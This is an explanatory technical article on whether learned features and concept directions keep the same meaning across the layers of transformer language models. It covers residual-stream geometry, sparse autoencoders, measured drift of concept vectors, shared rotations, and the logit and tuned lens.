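# Whether learned features keep the same meaning across the layers of a transformer

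## Features, the residual stream and three meanings of "the same feature"

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Dozens of layers update that vector in turn, and its final version determines which token the model predicts next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these vectors represent and how the layers compute with them. Researchers usually describe both in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog".

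Researchers mostly look for features one layer at a time. A 30-layer model then yields 30 separate lists of features, and entries on different lists often seem to concern the same thing. Whether they are the same feature matters in practice. A monitor that looks for a pattern at layer 10 may fail at layer 20. An explanation of the model also gets much shorter if a feature that persists for 15 layers counts once instead of 15 times. Whether two features are the same depends on what "the same" means, and the literature uses the phrase in at least three ways.

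### How layers write to the residual stream

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that act on it. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, transforms each position on its own. Both parts compute an output from the current stream and add it to the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

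$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The bare $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h'_\ell$ on the right-hand sides are the skip connection, which carries the old stream forward as it was. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the recursion into a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

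The stream after layer 20 is therefore the original token embedding $h_0$ plus 40 outputs, two from each layer.

This additive picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition. A late layer can read what an early layer wrote even if no layer in between acted on it. Multiplying the early layer's output weights by the late layer's input weights gives a measure of how much of the early layer's output the late layer reads.

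The equations above leave out normalization. Before each part reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length (RMSNorm), and some models first subtract the mean of its entries (LayerNorm). Most of this folds into the neighbouring weights, but the rescaling determines whether angles between directions are meaningful.

### Directions and superposition

Most work on features assumes that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of possible stream vectors. On this linear representation hypothesis the stream is approximately a weighted sum,

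$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a model spreads a feature over several dimensions or encodes it nonlinearly. Everything below about "the direction of a feature" inherits that weakness.

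A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two features along overlapping directions.

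*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses three features in a plane to show why superposition works better when features are rarely active. The features have unit directions 120° apart, so any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, then projecting the stream onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the features exactly. If all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the stream looks as if no feature were active. Superposition causes this kind of interference only when features are active at the same time.

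### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, nobody can read them off the individual coordinates of the stream. The standard tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder first computes a list of non-negative strengths $z$, and a decoder then rebuilds the vector:

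$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each decoder direction $d_i$ usually has length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Others have since applied the method to the residual stream of much larger models.

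Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. It is an estimate of a feature and can be a poor one. The penalty also biases the estimate of a feature's strength. For a single feature of true strength $a$, minimizing $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the strength even when the feature is clearly present. Newer variants avoid this bias. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged.

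Each latent has two vectors, which can point in different directions. The encoder direction (a row of $W_e$) detects the latent, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Suppose feature A lies along $(1,0)$ and is the only feature in the plane. The obvious detector is also $(1,0)$. If a later layer introduces feature B along $(0.71, 0.71)$, a linear detector for A that ignores B has to be perpendicular to B, so it becomes $(1,-1)$. The detector has turned by 45° even though feature A has not moved. Anyone comparing a feature's direction at two layers therefore has to say which vector they mean, and the decoder direction is usually the safer choice.

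### Reasons to expect persistence, and reasons not to

The skip connection is a simple reason to expect features to last. A vector that one layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer removes it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical circuit. Two features are present over five layers, and the model combines them into another feature that appears at the third of those layers and stays. Separate SAEs at each layer would find 13 latents where the model has three features, and most of the arrows in the resulting diagram would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

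The argument gives only a default, and a layer can depart from it. A layer that reads a feature can add anything to the stream in response, including the negative of what it read. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in 2021. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they would subtract what they detected, and some attention heads seemed to do something similar. The researchers suggested that these components clear space in a crowded stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their results.

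A layer can also rewrite a feature without losing it, by removing it from one direction and adding it back along another. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MLPs do this often, because the feature directions they measured changed substantially from layer to layer but stayed far more similar than chance would predict.

### Why a direction at one layer is comparable with a direction at another

One objection to comparing directions at all is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically. If the coordinates are arbitrary, the angle between a direction at layer 5 and one at layer 20 might seem arbitrary too.

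It isn't, because the rotation has to be the same everywhere. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing language models, proved the invariance for transformers with RMSNorm. Take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one that preserves lengths and angles. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by $Q$, and everything that reads from it by the inverse $Q^\top$. The embedding now produces $Qh_0$. Normalization only divides by length, which $Q$ leaves alone, so it passes the rotation through. Each layer undoes the rotation as it reads, computes what it always computed, and writes its output $f(h)$ as $Qf(h)$. The skip connection then adds

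$$Qh + Qf(h) = Q\big(h+f(h)\big),$$

which is the old result, rotated. The final output matrix undoes $Q$ and the predictions are unchanged. So are the cosines between directions, at whatever layers they sit, because $(Qu)^\top(Qv)=u^\top v$.

If the rotation differs on each side of a layer, $Q_1$ before and $Q_2$ after, the layer's weights can be adjusted to output $Q_2 f(h)$, but the skip connection still delivers $Q_1h$. The sum equals $Q_2(h+f(h))$ for every $h$ only if $Q_1=Q_2$. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, makes this point and notes an exception for layers whose own output is much larger than what the skip connection carries. In its small check on a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters, one shared rotation left the predicted distributions essentially unchanged, while giving each weight matrix its own random rotation shifted them significantly.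 Applying a rotation at a single point requires altering the skip connection itself, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), another compression method, does.

The angles are the same across equivalent models only because of normalization. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace $Q$, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains. For example, stretching the vertical axis tenfold would give an equivalent model, but it would turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,10)$ and reduce its cosine with $(1,0)$ from 0.71 to 0.10. RMSNorm rules out such stretches because they change lengths unevenly. LayerNorm is slightly stricter because subtracting the mean singles out the direction whose entries are all equal, according to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026).

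The objection does hold for two separately trained models, which have no skip connection between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that such models compute the same function in residual stream coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. Fitting one rotation matrix on a single batch of activations was enough to transfer SAE dictionaries from one model to the other.

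In trained models, the individual coordinates are somewhat special, which the theory doesn't predict. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales updates one coordinate at a time. This affects which of many equivalent networks training produces, so the argument about shared rotations still holds.

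Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, it makes sense to compare directions across layers, but addition doesn't determine whether their meanings match. For interpretation, two layers share a coordinate frame only if a given direction means the same thing in both. Features can move to different directions from one layer to the next even when the axes stay fixed.

### Three criteria, and an example in two dimensions

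Take a latent at an early layer and a latent at a later one. They might count as the same feature on any of these grounds:

- **Same direction.** The cosine between their decoder directions is close to 1.
- **Same inputs.** They are active on the same tokens, with strengths that rise and fall together.
- **Same effect.** Changing the feature's strength at either layer changes later computation in the same way, for instance by shifting the next-token probabilities equally.

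Lindsey and colleagues explicitly distinguish a feature's direction from the inputs that activate it. They contrast earlier work by Yun and co-authors, which identified a feature by one direction at all layers, with their own dictionaries, called crosscoders, which identify it by those inputs. A feature's downstream effects are separate from both. Bricken and colleagues could use these effects as an independent check on their latents because, as they note, an SAE's training does not use them. Shi and colleagues also treat causal use as a different level from recovering a direction, since a network may carry a direction that it never uses.

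A two-dimensional stream is enough to show that a feature can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose a feature lies along $(1,0)$, so that the stream is $(1,0)$ when the feature is present and $(0,0)$ when it is absent. One layer then acts on the stream.

| What the layer does | Stream afterwards, feature present | Cosine with $(1,0)$ | Same inputs? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | $(1,0)$ | 1 | Yes | Yes, if later layers read it |
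| Reads it and adds $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 0.71 | Yes | Yes along $(1,1)$, only partly along $(1,0)$ |
| Adds $(0,1)$ and erases the original | $(0,1)$ | 0 | Yes | Yes along $(0,1)$, no along $(1,0)$ |

In the middle row the cosine is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so a strict test of direction fails. But the original component is intact, because projecting the new stream onto $(1,0)$ still gives 1. The layer has added a second copy in an orthogonal direction, so a cosine of 0.71 doesn't imply that the feature has lost anything. Real layers read the stream after normalization, which here weakens the old reading by the same factor of 0.71 because the vector has grown longer. In the bottom row the cosine is 0 and a detector for the old direction finds nothing, although the feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before.

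The effect column depends on how one intervenes. In the bottom row, adding a little of $(1,0)$ before the layer produces a little of $(0,1)$ after it, so adding the same amount of $(0,1)$ after the layer has the same effect. Someone who reused the old direction after the layer would add $(1,0)$, which no longer represents the feature, and might wrongly conclude that the feature had stopped having an effect.

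A feature's direction can also stay the same while its effect or its inputs change. Suppose the layer leaves $(1,0)$ in place while its attention copies the information to another token, and nothing later reads $(1,0)$ at the original position. Direction and inputs both match perfectly across the layer, but changing the feature at that position alters the prediction only if the change is made before the layer. Or suppose the layer erases the feature and a later layer writes an unrelated feature in the same direction, which is at least plausible in a crowded stream. The cosine between the two features is then 1, even though their inputs have nothing in common.

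The available tests differ in which of these meanings they check. Comparing concept vectors (the difference between mean activations on texts with and without a concept) tests direction for one concept at a time, and reading one layer in another layer's coordinates tests direction for the whole stream. Matching the latents of single-layer SAEs tests direction if they are matched by decoder direction, and activation if they are matched by which tokens activate them. A multi-layer SAE, which uses the same weights at several layers, assumes that direction stays fixed and can show whether a latent is active at many layers. A crosscoder instead assumes a single pattern of activation and lets the directions vary. Checking whether a crosscoder latent really depends on every layer it spans tests that assumption. Testing sameness of effect requires changing a feature inside the model and measuring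 what follows, even when a traced circuit of layer-skipping features looks convincing.

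## Measuring how far a concept's direction moves between layers

The most direct way to test whether a feature keeps its direction is to estimate a single concept's direction separately at every layer and measure the angles between the estimates. This needs no SAE and little computation. Several researchers did it in 2026, and they agree that the direction usually moves a lot. The movement is harder to interpret, because vectors that represent no concept can move just as much.

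### The procedure

The first step is to collect contrasting texts. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used about 250 sentence pairs for each of 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency. In each pair, one sentence expresses the concept and the other is closely matched but meant not to express it. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space", and contrasted each concept with the average over all 201.

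The researcher then runs the texts through the model and records the residual stream after every layer, in both studies at the last token. If $\mu^+_\ell$ is the mean over texts with the concept at layer $\ell$, and $\mu^-_\ell$ is the mean over the contrasting texts, the concept vector and its cosine with the vector at another layer $m$ are

$$v_\ell = \mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell, \qquad \cos(v_\ell, v_m) = \frac{v_\ell \cdot v_m}{\|v_\ell\|\,\|v_m\|}.$$

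The last step is to find two baselines, because a cosine of 0.6 means little on its own. One is the cosine expected if the direction hadn't moved, given the noise in the estimates. The other is the cosine expected for an arbitrary direction.

### Choices that change the answer

**Centring.** A concept's vector also includes whatever else distinguishes its texts from the contrasting texts. Subtracting the mean activation for texts about cooking and law from the mean for texts about rings leaves mostly a direction for mathematics in general. Gangloff found that vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 with each other when they were built against a single baseline corpus. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts, which is called centring, brought this average to about zero.

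A shared component would distort comparisons between layers as well as within one. Suppose it makes up 75% of a vector's squared length and has a cosine of 0.95 between two layers, while the part specific to the concept has a cosine of only 0.40. If the two parts stay perpendicular, the measured cosine is $0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.40\approx0.81$. This is about twice the cosine of the concept-specific part, so the concept would look more stable than it is.

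Distance is a poor measure of how far a direction has turned, because the stream's norm grows with depth. In the 12-layer models that Oskin (2026) trained for *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, the norm grew by a factor of 1.74 between layers 8 and 11. A vector that grows by that factor without turning moves 0.74 of its original length, the same distance as if it had turned 43° at constant length. Cosines avoid this problem because they ignore length. However, the old direction can still be readable when the cosine is low, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

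**Noise.** A mean over a few hundred texts is only an estimate. The usual check is to split the texts in half, compute the vector from each half at the same layer and take the cosine between the two. If each pair of texts contributes independent noise, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks its squared size by a factor of $n$, and the expected cosine is

$$\frac{1}{1+c/n},$$

where $c$ is the squared size of the noise in one pair relative to that of the true vector. Henry gives $c\approx3.3$ for GPT-2 and $c\approx49$ for Gemma-2-2B. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula predicts cosines of 0.97 and 0.72. The measured value for Gemma-2-2B was 0.760, while seven other models scored between 0.966 and 0.975. Gemma does represent the concepts, since a trained linear classifier could pick them out almost perfectly in most cases. But 250 pairs were too few for a stable difference of means, and anyone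 who skipped the check would mistake the movement of noise for the movement of a concept.

The split-half cosine also helps in judging whether other cosines are high or low. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion directions in a speech model. Two estimates of the "angry" direction, made from halves of the data with different speakers, had a cosine of only 0.65. The cosine between "angry" and "surprise" was 0.60, so the model's directions for the two emotions were barely distinguishable. Using the same speakers for both directions accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions.

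**Shared texts.** The same problem arises between layers, because researchers normally use the same texts at every layer. The residual stream carries any accidental peculiarity of those texts from one layer to the next, which raises the cosine. This happened in Gangloff's measurements. The split-half reliability of a concept vector was about 0.70 in the middle layers, which by the formula above corresponds to roughly 0.82 for full-sized samples. If the noise at two layers were independent, even a direction that hadn't moved would have a cosine of no more than about 0.82. The measured cosine between adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90.

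One remedy is to create pseudo-concepts by drawing texts at random from the whole pool and treating them as if they were about one concept. The resulting vector contains only accidental differences between texts, so its drift shows how much an arbitrary difference of means moves between layers. Another remedy is to estimate the direction from half the texts at one layer and from the other half at the next layer.

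### Large turns in 29 models

Henry (2026) measured the most models. *The Concept Allocation Zone* compares a concept's direction at the two ends of a zone, Henry's term for a range of layers where the concept forms. At each layer, Henry divides the distance between the two groups' means by the typical spread within each group. This separation score rises and falls with depth, and the low points between its peaks mark the boundaries between zones. The zones together cover every layer, and a concept has 2.2 zones per model on average.

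Across 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the mean cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone was 0.285, or an angle of about 73°. More than 90% of model-concept pairs scored below 0.5. GPT-2 had the lowest average, at 0.103, and Qwen2.5-3B had the highest, at 0.489. These figures use the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as not having moved.

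Henry compares the 0.285 with a noise floor of 0.970, the average split-half cosine in the seven models with stable estimates. The gap is far too large for noise to explain easily, but Henry acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. Henry measured the floor at the layer where separation peaks and the estimate is cleanest, but not at the first layer of a zone, which is noisier.

The mean also depends on where the zones begin and end. Wider zones had lower cosines (the correlation with width was −0.53), so different settings for finding the zones would change the mean even if the models stayed the same. Averaging over zones directly, instead of first within each pair of model and concept, raises the mean to 0.342.

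These figures come from the second version of the paper, from August 2026, which withdraws several claims made in May. In the first version, Henry gave the mean as 0.233 and claimed that once a direction had formed, it stayed stable through the remaining layers. The evidence was an average cosine of 0.942 across the step out of a zone, but this included cases that compared the final layer with itself, which always gives 1. Without those cases the average is 0.828, a rotation of about 34° in a single layer, and Henry no longer makes any claim about whether the direction lasts until the output. Henry also withdrew claims that two kinds of attention differ, that there is a threshold at 400 to 500 million parameters, and that Gemma-2 encodes concepts more precisely than other models.

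The most important retraction concerns the first version's advice to read a concept just after its zone ends, when its direction has supposedly stopped turning. To test this advice, Henry removed the concept's direction from the stream at a chosen layer and measured how well the final layer still separated the two kinds of sentence. Removing it just after each zone suppressed the concept more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But the layer after a zone is usually deeper than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

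In the first version, the recommended layers easily beat a control for depth, but that control removed the direction at a single, fairly early layer. The recommended method removed it at 2.6 layers on average, some of them close to the output. With one control layer of similar depth for each zone, the recommended layers did better in only 263 of 493 comparisons (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance ($p=0.46$). Even this control is imperfect, because in most cases Henry had to take at least one control layer from inside a zone, as the last zone always runs to the end of the network.

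The measurements of how far a concept's direction turns don't depend on this experiment. But there is no longer good evidence that a layer where the direction has stopped turning is a better place to find the concept than another layer of the same depth.

### Drift without a concept

A split-half floor can show that a direction moves more than estimation noise would explain, but not that the movement is related to the concept. Gangloff checked this with 20 pseudo-concepts, each made from 90 random texts, in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

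Real concept vectors had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts, made from random selections of texts, gave the same results. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of the concepts. A high cosine between neighbouring layers therefore isn't evidence that a vector represents anything.

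Ordinary drift of the kind Gangloff found in pseudo-concepts could produce most of the movement that Henry associates with a concept being assembled. The 29 models average about 27 layers and 2.2 zones each, so a typical zone spans about 12 layers, or 11 steps. If the cosine falls to 0.89 of its value at each step, it ends at $0.89^{11}\approx0.28$. This close match with 0.285 must be partly luck, because the models, texts and contrasts differ and Henry's turns are uneven from layer to layer.

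Some evidence suggests that the drift does not belong entirely to the residual stream. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracked persona vectors (concept vectors for character traits) through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they changed direction sharply at particular layers. At those layers, the models' activations on general text showed no significant change in Llama and much weaker changes in Qwen. One might expect a drift of the whole stream to shift both together. But whole activations contain a large component that all texts share, and if that component is stable, it can hide changes in the rest. The difference between the mean activations of random groups of texts would have been a better comparison, because subtracting the means removes the shared component.

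### Fitting one rotation to many concepts

If unrelated vectors drift at the same rate, the same transformation may be acting on all of them. Suppose two concepts lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ at one layer, and the next layer rotates everything by 90°. The concepts now lie along $(0,1)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$. Each concept's new direction has a cosine of 0 with its direction at the previous layer, but the cosine between the two concepts is still 0.6.

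Gangloff found roughly this pattern by making a table of the similarities between every pair of concepts at each layer, then correlating the tables from two layers. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99, far higher than the cosine similarity between any single concept's directions in different layers.

Orthogonal Procrustes fitting tests directly for a shared rotation. Put the concept vectors from one layer in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from a later layer in the same rows of $Y$. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$. Because $R$ preserves lengths,

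$$\|XR-Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y),$$

so only the last term depends on $R$. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ turns that trace into a sum of the non-negative singular values in $\Sigma$, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix $V^\top R^\top U$. No such entry can exceed 1, and all of them equal 1 when $R=UV^\top$, which is therefore the best fit.

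A flexible enough map can fit anything, so the useful test is on concepts left out of the fit. In two dimensions, suppose one concept's direction moves from $(1,0)$ to $(0.87,0.48)$ between layers, and another's moves from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.48,0.87)$. The fitted map is a rotation of 29°. A third concept along $(0.71,0.71)$ should then move to $(0.28,0.96)$. If it doesn't, the three concepts don't share the same rotation.

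Gangloff fitted the map on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors for the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual ones, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming the vectors had not moved. For adjacent layers, the cosines were 0.94 to 0.98 with the map and 0.87 to 0.96 without it. The map predicted the vectors better in all four models.

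Oskin ran a stricter version that used no concepts in the fit. The models had 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and the measurements come from the five of nine ordinary training runs that produced a usable model. For each step between layers, Oskin fitted one rotation to about 250,000 stream vectors from ordinary text, then applied it to the concept directions. The rotations explained 0.93 of the variation in the concept directions at the next layer, compared with 0.76 when assuming the directions didn't move. Rotations fitted on different text did 98 to 99% as well.

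The concept directions turned by about 29° per layer. Two unit vectors 29° apart have a squared distance of $2-2\cos 29^\circ\approx0.25$, so if the score is one minus the squared error, it should be about 0.75, which is close to the 0.76. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.93 means that the concepts end up about 15° from where the shared rotation puts them. The rotation then accounts for about 70% of the squared movement, and the rest varies from concept to concept.

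### Why a layer would turn everything together

Because of the skip connection, a layer can only turn a vector by adding another vector to it. To turn a vector 29° without changing its length, the layer has to add one about half as long as the original ($2\sin 14.5^\circ\approx0.50$), and it would have to do this consistently for every direction involved.

Oskin's explanation starts from the best linear approximation of a layer. If the layer adds $w$ to a stream $h$, one can fit a matrix $A$ so that $w\approx Ah$, which makes the next stream roughly $(I+A)h$. Any invertible matrix factors into a rotation (again possibly with a reflection) and a stretch along perpendicular axes. The rotation factor of $I+A$ is the turn that all directions share.

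How much the layer turns the stream depends on how far $A$ is from symmetric. In two dimensions, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.55\\0.55&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is purely antisymmetric, meaning that swapping rows and columns reverses its sign. It turns every vector by 29° and lengthens it by 14%, for example sending $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.55)$. A moderate symmetric $A$ only stretches. Stretching can still change the direction of individual vectors, for example by sending $(1,1)$ to $(1.5,1)$, but the changes differ between vectors and have no common rotation.

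In the trained models, the antisymmetric part of $A$ had a relative size of 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix, so the layers are nearly as asymmetric as they would be by chance. Oskin gives two reasons. First, a layer reads the stream with one set of weights and writes to it with another, and nothing makes their product symmetric. Second, the layer is nonlinear, which in Oskin's measurements affected which way the stream turned more than how far it turned.

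This account would also explain Gangloff's results for pseudo-concepts. If roughly the same matrix acts on everything in the residual stream, a random difference of means should drift like a real concept's direction.

In Oskin's stream vectors, the best single rotation explained only 0.33 of the change over layers 1 to 6 and 0.38 over layers 8 to 11, so layers do not mainly rotate the stream. Most of the later stream was new content, so the shared rotation describes only how concept directions change from one layer to the next.

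### How the turns add up

Gangloff's cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 per layer corresponds to a turn of about 27°, which is surprisingly close to Oskin's 29° given that the models differ in size by a factor of at least 50. The total rotation over several layers depends on how the successive turns are oriented. If four turns of 27° all followed one arc, the direction would end up 108° from its start, with a cosine of −0.31. If each turn went in a new, unrelated direction, the cosines would multiply, giving $0.89^4\approx0.63$. Gangloff measured 0.58 to 0.79. So the turns seem to go in largely unrelated directions, perhaps partly reversing earlier ones, instead of continuing along one arc.

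The rate varies. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions meant to make four chat models take more or fewer risks. The absolute cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 at two layers apart, and close to that of random vectors at eight. This table compares the measurements with a steady decay of 0.89 per layer.

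| Measurement | Layers apart | Cosine | At 0.89 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, 12-layer models | 1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gangloff, mathematical concepts | 4 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.63 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, most risk directions | 2 | about 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Same study, most risk directions | 8 | near 0 | 0.39 |
| Same study, risk persona | 14–16 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Henry, ends of a zone | about 11 | 0.285 | 0.28 |

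The risk persona direction is an exception to the general drift. Kocielnik and colleagues made it by having the model answer as someone "risk-seeking and bold" and averaging the activations over its responses, whereas most of the other directions came from a single token at the end of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens might isolate something more persistent, or it might include a stable component that has little to do with risk, like the shared component that centring removes. The reported cosines don't distinguish these possibilities.

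*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) may contain another exception. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors for three different cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. A fourth cue's vector didn't align with them. A vector for one of the same cues, built from a different dataset at layer 3, also didn't align with its counterparts from later layers.

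It is safest to estimate a concept vector separately at each layer where it will be used. Henry mentions a small pilot on steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change the model's output. With one concept in one model, a single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deeper layers, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect of any method tried. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise compute the cosine between two concepts' vectors within each layer, then average the cosines across layers. Averaging each concept's vectors across layers first changed their results by a factor of about eight.

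### Do the relations between concepts really stay fixed?

Gangloff's similarity tables, the predictions for held-out concepts, and Oskin's rotation fitted without concepts all suggest that individual directions move between layers while the relations between them stay the same. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that their risk directions fell into the same groups at every depth in all four models, even as the directions themselves turned.

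The relations are only approximately fixed, though. Gangloff's fitted map was more accurate than assuming the directions didn't move, but it was still off by 24° to 38° on held-out concepts over four layers. The cosines between layers also fell into three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models, so a concept's direction is more stable within a block than across a boundary.

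Using the same texts at every layer is a more serious problem. Gangloff warns that it can inflate both the correlation between similarity tables and the success of the fitted map. Using different texts at each layer would remove the shared noise, but texts on the same subject would still share vocabulary. In Gangloff's data, simple word counts separated the concepts better than the model's activations did, and they accounted for everything the concept vectors captured about which mathematical structures are close to each other. So the relations may be stable across layers partly because texts about groups and texts about rings use similar words, whichever layer is measured. This objection applies less to Oskin's version, because its rotation came from ordinary text, but Oskin tested it only on very small models.

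Unlike an SAE latent, a concept vector averages over everything that distinguishes one set of texts from another, which may involve many features. Henry compared concept vectors with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and found that the best-matching latents had cosines of only 0.51 to 0.84 with them. Suppose two latents keep the fixed directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ throughout the network. If texts about a concept activate only the first at layer 10 but both equally at layer 15, the concept vector turns by 45° although neither latent has moved. Oskin's shared rotation suggests that changes in the mix of active features don't explain all of the drift, but measuring how much comes from the features themselves requires following individual latents from layer to layer.

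## Testing whether layers read the same coordinates

Concept vectors turn by nearly 30° per layer, but the angle alone doesn't show whether the turn affects later layers. The model's own weights allow a more direct test. If two layers share a coordinate frame, weights or directions that fit the residual stream at one should also work at the other. Researchers have tested this by decoding intermediate states with the output weights, running layers out of order, and adding a direction at a layer other than the one it came from.

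### Decoding an intermediate state

After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores, called logits, into next-token probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to the stream after an earlier layer:

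$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The final stream is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. If the lens produces sensible words at layer 20, the final decoder can read at least part of layer 20's stream without translation.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some words. Its average distribution differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the final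 outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned translator in front of the decoder at each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

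Layers can need a translator even if they use the same coordinates, because a constant offset is enough to break the logit lens. Suppose the decoder reads token A along $(1,0)$ and token B along $(0,1)$. At some middle layer, the stream is $(1,3)$ when the model will predict A and $(0,4)$ when it will predict B, and the later layers always add $(0,-3)$. The logit lens picks B both times. A translator that only adds $(0,-3)$ fixes this, and the directions keep their meaning, since the difference between the two states is $(1,-1)$ both before and after.

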